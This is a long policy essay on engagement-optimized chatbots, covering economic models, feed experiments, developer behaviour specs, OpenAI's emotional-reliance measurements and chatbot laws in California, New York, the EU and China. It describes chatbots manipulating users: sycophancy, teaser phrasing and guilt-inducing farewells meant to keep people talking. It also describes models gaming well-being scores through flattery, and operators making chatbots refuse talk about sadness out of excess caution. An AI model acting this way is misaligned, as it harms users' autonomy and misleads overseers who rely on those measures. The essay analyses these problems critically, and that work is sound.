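Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, the level that maximizes use leaves the user with no net value. Above that level, the user stays away altogether, so as moreishness rises, engagement climbs steadily and then collapses. Users also get no net value in Ichihashi and Kim's model, but the platform there is trying to make money from their time, while the operator in Kleinberg and colleagues' model means well.

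The collapse would at least be a warning, but it depends on users knowing the true value of p. If p rises to 0.9, the net value of a visit is 5 − 9 = −4. A naive user who believes p is still 0.8 expects a net value of 1, so they keep coming back and read 19 replies each time.

Making a chatbot more engaging isn't always bad for users. A warmer tone might make it harder to leave but also more enjoyable. Suppose v increases with p as v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user is then best off when p is 0.5, which gives 11 replies and a net value of 6, compared with 5 for the original. An operator that maximizes conversation length would raise p to about 0.9, where the user reads almost 19 replies and gains nothing. Removing everything that makes a chatbot pleasant would also be a mistake.

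User-side tools can have the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser extension that reorders content according to what a person clicks on would also favor engagement. Time2Stop avoided this by asking people whether they were overusing their phones. An operator also needs some information besides people's behavior, though Kleinberg and colleagues think that even a small amount could help.

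### Experiments with different feeds

The simplest alternative to an engagement objective is to have none. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). They found that this substantially reduced users' time and activity on the platforms but had no significant effect on how users felt about their political opponents.

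The trial mainly concerned political attitudes, so it doesn't show whether people were happier with the time they still spent. A chronological feed also orders posts without estimating what a user wants, so it could bury a close friend's news under 20 posts from a shop.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users to rate two sets of tweets, collected in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the other was the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which had come from the ranking.

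Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But participants were only slightly more likely to say they wanted to see tweets like the ones it chose (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations). The ranking also selected angrier tweets and made readers angrier, though slightly happier too.

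The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by what each person said they wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked feed, and more happiness. It was also less politically hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed. Giving people what they ask for may therefore show them more of what they already agree with, and a chatbot that followed users' stated wishes could flatter them for the same reason.

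This is good evidence that what people spend time on can differ from what they say they want. But nobody used the simulated feed, so it is unclear whether people would have spent less time on it or stayed satisfied with it. The feed was also drawn from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement.

Operators have published few tests that gave up some short-term use to improve long-term retention. Chai's comparison of reward models comes close, because it suggests an operator may be able to give up long conversations without losing users. But this only replaces one kind of engagement, conversation length, with another, retention.

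### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and Anthropic uses its document in training Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests. It says Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for finished code instead of learning to write it. When someone turns to Claude for emotional support, it says Claude should provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

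This is close to asking Claude to serve the reflective side in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. But Claude must usually rely on a conversation with the impulsive side to infer what the person would endorse. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude's behavior may not always match their intentions.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its October 2025 version, forbids the company's models from entering into any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions" (OpenAI, 2025). A model may be warm toward a lonely user, but it must not flirt or become more intimate on its own initiative. Neither users nor outside developers can override this rule, so in principle it also covers companion apps that other companies build with OpenAI's models.

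Another rule bars the models from pursuing goals of their own, including revenue for OpenAI. For instance, the model shouldn't push a subscription on a free-plan user who is short of money and needs only occasional help. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), this section also commits the company to optimizing replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

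That commitment matters because a rule about the chatbot's own goals would not stop OpenAI from releasing whichever version keeps people talking longest. Its weak point is the word "non-beneficial", because OpenAI has to decide which hours benefit users, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, usage data alone isn't enough to determine that.

According to The Decoder, a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. The paper shows how a growth plan can conflict with both of these rules. It doesn't show that OpenAI has broken them, because the company added them later that year.

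### What developers have measured

OpenAI has published figures on one part of the problem, emotional reliance, which it defines as signs that someone is attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users show possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week. The technology newsletter Platformer put this at about 1.2 million people, based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and its estimate could change considerably.

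In October 2025, the company updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better in these conversations. It measured the improvement in three ways.

| Conversations tested | Older model | Change after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Recent conversations with real users | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, graded automatically | GPT-5 from August 2025 | Replies that met the guidelines rose from 50% to 97% |
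| Difficult conversations graded by clinicians (n = 507) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

The automatic grades imply that failures fell by 94 percent, more than twice the improvement clinicians found. The clinicians compared the new model with a different older one, so the gap doesn't prove that the automatic grades were too generous, but the clinicians' result is the more cautious figure. Clinicians' agreement on what counts as a good reply ranged from 71 to 77 percent across the mental health topics in the study.

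The August score also shows how little people can learn from a general assurance. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 had brought "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. On the later test, that version of GPT-5 met the guidelines in only about half of the conversations. The test deliberately used hard cases, so the failure rate in everyday use was much lower.

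All three measurements concern the chatbot's replies, so they don't show whether attached users became less attached, saw their friends more or spent less time with ChatGPT. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to someone who prefers talking to AI, the chatbot says it wants to add to what other people give the user, not replace them. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier than talking to people. The question may be helpful, but it also gives the user a reason to send another message.

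OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, so these numbers no longer describe the product. The company's decision to include emotional reliance in the standard safety tests for later models may matter more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists the emotional reliance score beside those for hate speech and self-harm, which makes it harder for a later version to get worse without the company noticing.

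OpenAI has also changed a chatbot behavior more closely tied to retention. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrases resemble the hint that worked best in the farewell experiments, so the change goes in the right direction. But OpenAI doesn't say in the notes how common these phrases were or how much rarer they became.

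The available figures for Claude concern sycophancy. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), used an automatic classifier on conversations where people wanted personal guidance and found sycophancy in 9 percent of them overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. People may particularly need a second opinion on these two subjects. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* also focuses on sycophancy, and on how Claude responds to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. A model could avoid sycophancy and respond well to people at risk, yet still prolong conversations.

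### Protests over GPT-4o

Some people don't want a less engaging chatbot, as users showed when they protested against both withdrawals of GPT-4o.

These protests are better evidence of what people want on reflection than long sessions are, because writing a public complaint takes more thought than answering one more message. But people may value something more when they are about to lose it, which could explain why sadness rose mainly in the last week of the trial by Kirk and colleagues. People can also sincerely love a chatbot that is making them more dependent, and the clinicians found more undesired replies from GPT-4o than from the updated GPT-5.

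The protests are weak evidence of how users would react to a changed objective, because people lost a whole model, including its tone, habits and strengths, not just its tendency to flatter. An operator could instead adjust one behavior at a time, as OpenAI did with the teasers.

It could also give people longer to adjust. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final withdrawal from ChatGPT 15 days in advance, but later gave users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before retiring o3. More notice might have been kinder to GPT-4o's users, though the sadness that Kirk and colleagues observed suggests it could also have prolonged their distress.

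### Competition and gaming

A company that stops rewarding its chatbot for engagement may lose users to one that continues to, depending partly on how naive users are. In the earlier example of a chatbot that becomes more enjoyable as it becomes harder to leave, a restrained version with p at 0.5 is worth 6 to the user, and a less restrained version with p at 0.8 is worth 4.2. A sophisticated user would choose the restrained version. A naive user, who doesn't account for the unwanted replies, would expect the two versions to be worth 7 and 8.2, and would choose the less restrained one.

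Restraint could therefore help a chatbot compete for people who have already noticed that they talk to chatbots too much, but put it at a disadvantage with everyone else. The wellness app whose farewells were never manipulative shows that a restrained product can exist, but not that it can win most of the market. Rules that apply to every operator would remove much of this disadvantage.

A company that rewards its chatbot for some measure of well-being instead of engagement faces another problem, because the chatbot can learn to improve the measure without improving anyone's life. If the company asks users at the end of each chat whether they are glad they had it, and rewards the chatbot for "yes", flattery would raise the score. Flattery would help less if the company asked the next morning, but the chatbot could still learn to convince users that staying up late was good for them. The models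 that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned shortcuts of this kind.

OpenAI's emotional-reliance scores have a related weakness. The company wrote detailed guidelines for good and bad replies, then used the same guidelines to teach the model and to measure its progress. A model could learn to follow them, for instance by regularly mentioning friends and family, and still be just as hard to leave.

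Keeping some measures out of training would help. An operator could train the model on one set of guidelines, then ask a random sample of users a month later whether they were using the chatbot as they had intended. If the model's score on the guidelines rises but the survey answers don't improve, the model has probably learned to raise its score without helping users do what they intended. The company could still game the survey by picking the version with the best results, but that would be harder than gaming a score the model trains on directly.

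### Who decides what is good for the user

An operator that stops giving people whatever keeps them talking may end up deciding for them what is good. Both companies say they want to avoid this. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about users' well-being "without being paternalistic", and to treat people as intelligent adults who can judge what is good for them. OpenAI argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions for a very large number of people.

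*Claude's AI Constitution Series* (Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues) objects that Anthropic leaves important ethical terms undefined, and recommends basing them on human rights law. That might limit a company's discretion on serious matters such as discrimination, but it would not help much in deciding whether someone should chat for another hour.

An engagement objective isn't neutral either. It rewards the chatbot for what people do at eleven at night, regardless of what they planned that morning. The operator makes a choice about its users with either objective, but it makes more money from the engagement objective.

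The best way around the problem is to ask users what they want. ChatGPT already has a menu in which users can adjust its warmth and tone. A similar menu could let them choose whether it ends answers with an offer to do more, reminds them of a bedtime, or refuses to talk after that time. The operator would then serve a goal the user had stated, much as a user-side tool does, and people happy with long conversations could leave the settings alone. As with time limits, many people would probably never open the menu, so the default would still matter a great deal.

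OpenAI's rules could undermine such a setting. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction overrides an earlier one from a source with the same authority. If someone saves "stop talking to me at ten" as an ordinary instruction and asks to continue at eleven, the later request takes precedence. In the terms of the present-bias model, the user's preference in the moment overrides their earlier plan. The chatbot may politely object when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect their final decision.

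OpenAI could fix this without deciding anything on the user's behalf. Its models give more authority to system messages, which OpenAI controls, than to anything users write. OpenAI could let people set a limit in a system message, with any changes taking effect no earlier than the next day. That would be a commitment device inside the chatbot, but OpenAI would run it and could later weaken it.

### What an outsider could check

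Users can't see what an operator rewarded when it trained or selected a model, whereas they can see whether a timer has closed an app. Published rules for model behavior help only to some extent. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target for behavior, not a full account of how it trains its models, and says its products don't yet fully meet it.

People outside the company also have to trust that the published rules are the real ones. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* includes the argument that publishing the full rules is of little use unless a company commits to keep publishing them. Otherwise, it could start following secret rules the next year without breaking any promise.

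Behavior is easier to check. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI has released to measure how well models follow its rules. Independent benchmarks such as DarkBench and HumaneBench test for replies that don't serve the user. DarkBench, for example, tests whether a model tries to keep people using it by acting like a friend.

Outsiders could also repeat the farewell audit whenever a company updates its chatbot. Suppose they send 1,000 goodbyes to each version, and the share of replies that discourage the user from leaving rises from 2 to 5 percent. With that many replies, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the rise. Outsiders could detect the change within days, but they couldn't tell from the audit whether the company intended it.

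Short tests also can't detect an attachment that grows over weeks. If a chatbot treats a few susceptible users differently, testers who all write like ordinary customers may never see it. Testers would also need to simulate lonely, credulous or dependent users, and continue some conversations over many days.

To check the chatbot's objective itself, an auditor would need internal records, such as what the reward models predict, which measures decide whether a new version is released, and the results of A/B tests. So far, the public has seen such details mostly after something went wrong, as with OpenAI's sycophantic update and Kentucky's complaint against TikTok.

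With those records, an auditor could check how often the company has released a version that reduced use because users said they preferred it. A company's releases are a fairly good guide to its priorities, even though Kleinberg and colleagues warn against inferring people's wishes from their behavior. If the company has tested hundreds of changes and never accepted a lasting fall in use, it is probably still selecting for engagement, regardless of its rules. The auditor would have to see every test, because otherwise the company could share only the one time it put users first.

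## Who the law makes responsible

Laws on engagement differ in who has to act. Some leave users to switch a feature off, while others require the operator to show a reminder or set a limit by default. A law can also forbid certain chatbot behavior or forbid the operator to pursue certain aims. Only a rule about aims deals directly with the engagement objective, but it is hard to enforce because outsiders rarely see a company's aims.

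| What the law requires | Example | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can switch a feature off | EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Adults | Proposed in November 2026 |
| The operator shows reminders | New York's AI companion law | All users | In force since November 2025 |
| The operator sets time limits by default | California's SB 1119 | Under-18s | Starts in July 2027 |
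| The operator prevents certain replies | California's SB 1119 | Under-18s | Starts in July 2027 |
| The operator may not aim for dependence | China's draft rules on human-like AI | All users | Draft of December 2025 |

All these rules cover chatbots. The best evidence on whether mandatory limits reduce use, however, comes from video games.

### From engagement to reminders

California's SB 243 began as a rule about engagement but ended up mostly requiring safety protocols and reminders. The version State Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging people to use them more or reply more often. It also covered rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines use to keep people playing. Padilla told reporters that users needed protection from the "predatory and addictive properties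 that we know chatbots have", according to StateScoop.

That clause would have protected adults as well as children, but it was very broad. A chatbot that offers to turn a recipe into a shopping list is encouraging another reply, so even a helpful offer like that could have put its operator in violation. Legislators removed the clause before they passed the bill.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) summarizes the law as enacted. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must tell adults that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would mistake it for one. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations.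 The committee says this definition can include general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

A teenager who chats for two hours and 50 minutes every evening would never see a reminder that appears only after three hours.

New York's law uses the same interval but applies to users of every age. At the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, operators of AI companions must tell users they are not talking to a human, and they must repeat this every three hours if the conversation continues. The notice doesn't have to suggest a break. Since most users already know they are talking to software, the notice probably does little to help them stop.

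### California's limits for minors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes it as part of a set of bills to protect children online. The law's short title, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

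GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. From July 1, 2027, an operator that lets children use a companion chatbot must apply these settings by default:

- A continuous session can last no more than one hour.
- The child can spend no more than two hours a day on all of that operator's companion chatbots.
- Push notifications are off.
- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones, though operators can allow some memory for 16- and 17-year-olds if they add safeguards.

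Only a parent who has linked their account to the child's can change these settings, so the time limits are hard limits for a child without a linked parent account. They are not commitment devices, because the child doesn't choose them. A 17-year-old who wants a 30-minute limit would have to ask a parent to set it or use a separate tool.

The June draft that the committee analyzed limited each "single conversation" to an hour, so a child might have reset the limit by opening a new chat. The final wording, a "single continuous usage session", closes that loophole but does not specify how long a break must last before a new session begins.

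The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child who uses chatbots from three companies could still spend six hours a day with them. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, separate caps worked better than a cap on total use. That advantage would be smaller here because an operator that also serves adults still gains from making the same chatbot more engaging.

SB 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often. That would cover many of the manipulative farewells De Freitas found on companion apps. The chatbot also may not claim to have emotions, encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support, or help them hide their use from their parents. California gives adults no comparable protection.

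The rule on sycophancy changed considerably between June and September. The June draft defined a sycophantic reply as one that validates a user's preferences or desires with the "primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". It prohibited such replies if they were likely to substantially impair the user's ability to decide for themselves. To prove a violation, a prosecutor might have needed to know why the operator had trained the model to give such replies, or how the replies affected use.

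The final law instead prohibits "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". A prosecutor can judge this from a transcript, but the rule covers less. A chatbot can affirm a child's side of a conflict without praising anyone, as the sycophantic chatbot did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

SB 1119 doesn't prohibit operators from rewarding a model for long conversations with children. It may make this harder, because it lets operators use children's personal information only for limited purposes, such as providing the service or protecting safety. Chai trained its reward models on users' conversations, and training them on children's conversations might break this rule. An operator could argue that the training was necessary to provide the service.

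Operators must have an independent auditor check their compliance by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which could include smaller companion apps. The auditor can see all documents reasonably necessary for the audit, but may have little reason to ask how the company chooses between versions of its chatbot, since the law has no rule about that. The June draft would have required annual audits and given researchers access to anonymized results. The final law gives the public only a high-level summary.

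Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but if the harm is emotional, they must show serious distress.

Minors could have neither the three-hour reminders nor the new time limits in the first half of 2027, unless another law fills the gap. SB 1119 repeals the reminders without giving a date, and most California laws take effect on January 1 of the following year. The new limits start six months later.

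### The European off switch

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would give adults more choice rather than limit their time. The Commission's case against TikTok relies on the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines. The new law would apply to any business that deals with consumers, so it would also cover a stand-alone chatbot.

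The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions on the proposal (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. This proposal and the KIDS Act, another recent Commission proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

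Article 17 deals with features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report on the draft, describes these interactions as an AI system simulating a personal relationship to keep the user engaged. The report also mentions notifications unrelated to the user's activity.

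Companies would have to let adults switch such features off. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that this duty covers features a company designed to encourage compulsive use and features it could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Including foreseeable effects is important for chatbots. OpenAI did not set out to make GPT-4o sycophantic, but a company that keeps selecting versions by how often users return could probably foresee that some users will find the chatbot hard to stop using.

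Switching off autoplay on a video site has an obvious effect, but the effect of switching off a chatbot's simulated relationship is less clear. The chatbot might stop claiming to miss the user yet still end every answer with a personal question.

If users can switch the feature back on immediately, the off switch works like a soft limit. A waiting period like the one in Phone Dashboard would make it a much better commitment device.

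Article 29 would prohibit companies from undermining these duties. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ban covers any conduct, including interface design. A company would probably violate it by hiding the off switch behind six menus. It might also violate the ban if its chatbot pleaded with the user to turn the relationship back on, although regulators would have to decide whether a chatbot's reply counts as the company's conduct.

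Article 10 of the proposal could apply even if the user never uses the switch. It bans interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and under the proposal, continuing to use a service can count as a commercial decision. A companion app that makes people feel guilty about leaving could therefore break the law without selling them anything. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover for the most serious cross-border violations.

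The Commission considered a stricter version of Article 17. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, its options in early 2025 included switching engagement features off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected doing this for all users in its impact assessment, partly because it could disrupt business models and users' experience. In the public consultation, 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be off unless people opted in. These respondents chose to take part and already favored regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what consumers in general want.

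### Rules about what operators may aim for

The draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 come closer to regulating what AI systems are optimized for. They would cover AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. They would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence.

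The ban would apply even if each reply looked harmless, because it concerns the purpose behind the service. But a company can aim for "retention" or "user satisfaction" and produce dependence as a side effect. Meta's published goals for its AI characters were breadth and depth of engagement, and a regulator would have to show that these amount to inducing dependence. Internal documents like those Kentucky's lawyers quoted about TikTok's time limit could help, but regulators often obtain them only after opening an investigation.

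A test based on foreseeable effects, as in Article 17, is easier to apply. A regulator could compare what the company knew with what it released, without proving that anyone wanted users to become dependent.

Besides the ban, the Chinese draft requires a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companionship services must give users an easy way to leave, may not obstruct them, and must stop promptly when someone asks to exit with a button or keyword. This last rule would rule out manipulative farewells, provided the operator recognizes the user's goodbye as a request to exit.

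### China's limits on video games

China has also tried hard limits on a large scale. From November 2019, companies had to restrict minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, with no play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Users had to register under their real names. In 2021, the government tightened the rules to allow minors to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

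Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion accounts in China for *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common after the 2019 rules. In any given week, an account was 1.14 times more likely to show heavy play than before. They had decided in advance to treat only a twofold change as meaningful, so they don't regard this as a real increase. A further analysis of the 2021 rules had similar results.

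The study is weaker evidence about children than about players overall, because the limits applied only to minors and the data did not identify players' ages. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the rules cut their number in half, the total number of heavy players would fall by only 10 percent, and a small increase among adults could hide that. The data also came from one part of the industry, where companies may have enforced the rules less strictly than the largest publishers did.

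Still, the study suggests that a strict legal limit may not work. Minors could get around the Chinese limits by borrowing an adult's account. Children could likewise get around SB 1119's limits by using a parent's ChatGPT account or claiming to be older. To tell whether the law's limits work, researchers would need to measure children's total chatbot use, not just the time on accounts that operators have classified as children's.

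### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), a founding work in the economic analysis of law, argues that responsibility should generally fall on whoever can avoid a harm at the lowest cost. For example, a factory can prevent saw injuries more cheaply by installing a guard than its workers can by learning never to slip.

Operators have a similar advantage with settings. If 10 million people each spend two minutes finding an off switch, that takes more than 330,000 hours in total, whereas the operator can change the default once. Operators also know from their own tests which features make people stay longer. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) calls the imbalance between companies and consumers structural, and argues that the Digital Fairness Act is an opportunity to blacklist unacceptable addictive designs.

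张 reports that the Commission, in its impact assessment, estimates the benefits of its proposal at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of people's lost time, and the continuing costs to businesses at €678 million, a ratio of about 20 to 1. But these estimates cover the entire proposal, including rules on subscriptions and misleading design, so they don't show that Article 17 alone would be worth its cost. They also depend on how the Commission values time that people regret spending.

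An operator can easily change the design, but it doesn't know which hours a particular user will regret. The user knows this better, at least when planning ahead. The most efficient arrangement may therefore be to let the user state a goal and require the operator to carry it out.

The default still matters for people who never state a goal, and an example shows when the Commission's choice would be a mistake. Suppose a feature makes 40 of 100 users worse off by 5 units each and the other 60 better off by 2 units each. If the feature is on by default and only a tenth of the 40 switch it off, the remaining 36 lose a total of 180 units. If it is off by default, and four-fifths of the 60 switch it on while the 40 leave it off, 12 people miss out on a total of 24 units.

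Off by default does better here because people who enjoy a feature notice when it is missing, while people who underestimate their self-control problem see no need to switch the feature off. At the same switching rates, off by default is better whenever the feature harms more than about 8 users in 100. Below that, the Commission's choice would be better. So few people have taken up voluntary limits that the one-in-ten assumption is realistic, but nobody knows how many people are worse off with a chatbot's simulated affection.

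However, operators would push users to change the default. If repeated prompts got 36 of the 40 vulnerable users to turn the feature on, the safer default would do no good. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), compares the proposed off switch to cookie banners. Companies made consent choices hard to navigate, and people's frustration then became an argument for weakening privacy law. The danger is at least as great with the opt-in system that many critics prefer, since it would give companies a reason to keep asking. The proposed blacklist would help by banning repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

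Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies accused of manipulation will defend themselves by saying that the user could have turned the feature off. This objection is persuasive, and legislators could meet it by stating that offering an off switch never excuses conduct the law otherwise prohibits.

Courts can make operators pay for harm without naming any features in advance. In March 2026, according to 张, a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google mainly liable for a young woman's psychological harm from social media and awarded $6 million. That sum would hardly affect either company, but many similar judgments might lead them to redesign their products. However, lawsuits come only after the harm, and they work better for severe harm than for minor harm such as an hour of lost sleep.

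### The case for leaving adults alone

ITIF, an American technology think tank, objects to the whole category of "addictive design" (ITIF, 2026). It says the Commission could not cite any clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that social media addiction isn't a recognized disorder. It also argues that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to any absorbing book or television program.

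ITIF is right that engagement is not addiction. Many participants in the Phone Dashboard study were content with how much they used their phones. But a law can protect people who are not ill, as consumer law already does by prohibiting false discounts. The better justification for Article 17 is the evidence that many people use some apps more than they want to.

The objection about vagueness is harder to answer. A company can't easily know how much use is excessive, and a novel that keeps someone up until two has much the same effect as a chatbot that does. One difference is that a chatbot, unlike a novel, can change what comes next when the user is about to stop. Regulators could also make the test more precise by comparing each person's use with goals that person stated beforehand, rather than setting one time limit for everyone.

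An off switch or a different default interferes very little with adults' freedom, because people can reverse either one. The Commission presents the proposal in these terms, with Commissioner Michael McGrath promising "more choice and control for consumers" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). A compulsory two-hour cap for adults would interfere more, because it would limit a disabled person who relies on a chatbot for company, or a programmer who uses one all day, in order to help people who could have set their own limit.

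### Children and age checks

Autonomy is a weaker objection when the users are children, who have less experience of their own habits and little influence over the products they use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a report finding that about half of teenagers had used companion chatbots and 11 percent used them daily. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argued in a statement from the California State Senate that technology companies had put profit ahead of children's safety for too long.

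A two-hour limit is still imprecise because, unless a parent intervenes, it applies equally to a 17-year-old practicing Spanish and a 10-year-old with a virtual boyfriend. Parents differ in how much time and technical skill they have, and the law keeps the default limits for children whose parents never link an account. This protects children with inattentive parents but gives the children no way to ask for an exception.

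Some operators may prefer to exclude minors altogether, because most of SB 1119's duties apply only to operators that admit children. Character.AI had already announced a ban on users under 18 after several lawsuits. Teenagers would lose whatever benefit they got from those services and might move to ones that follow the rules less carefully. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations opposed the June draft as too prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network warned of disproportionate costs for startups. The later exemption from audits partly addresses the concern about startup costs.

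Any rule that applies only to children requires the operator to find out who is a child. SB 1119 gives the operator two options. It can determine the user's age under a separate California law, which has phones and app stores report an age bracket to the app, disclosing much less than a passport scan would. Otherwise, the operator must give all users the protections meant for children, and it can't change the default time limits for anyone unless it actually knows that the person is an adult.

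An adult on a service that chose the second option would therefore face a two-hour daily cap until the operator learned their age. People would have to either reveal something about themselves or accept limits meant for children. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has long opposed mandatory age checks because they affect every user. The checks can exclude people who lack the right documents, create records that others might steal or misuse, and make it harder for adults to stay anonymous. These harms are especially serious with companion chatbots, which people may use to talk about their sexuality or mental health.

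Using an age bracket supplied by the phone addresses some of EFF's concerns, particularly about stolen documents, but it works less well on a shared family computer. New York's reminders and the EU's off switch avoid most of the problem because a company can offer them to everyone without knowing anyone's age.

### Free expression

Limits on chatbots can also restrict what people may read and write. In July 2026, the French parliament passed a ban on social media for children under 15, but the Constitutional Council blocked it. 张 reports that the council found problems with free expression, privacy and how the law would verify age. SB 1119 is milder because it lets children use chatbots for up to two hours a day, but similar objections could arise in American courts.

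Rules about time or notifications apply whatever the conversation is about, but rules about flattery, romance or claims to have emotions depend on what the chatbot writes. American courts usually examine laws that depend on content more strictly. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI. Even if chatbots have no right to speak, users may have a right to receive chatbots' replies.

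Vague rules can also lead companies to block more than the law requires. The ban on encouraging a child to rely on a chatbot for emotional support is sensible, but an operator facing a penalty for every affected child might have its chatbot end any conversation about sadness. To limit this, SB 1119 explicitly allows chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other dangers, but it has no similar provision for ordinary conversations, such as one about a bad day at school.

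A setting that adults choose for themselves raises fewer of these problems. Someone who tells a chatbot to stop flirting or asking personal questions gives up only their own access to those replies.
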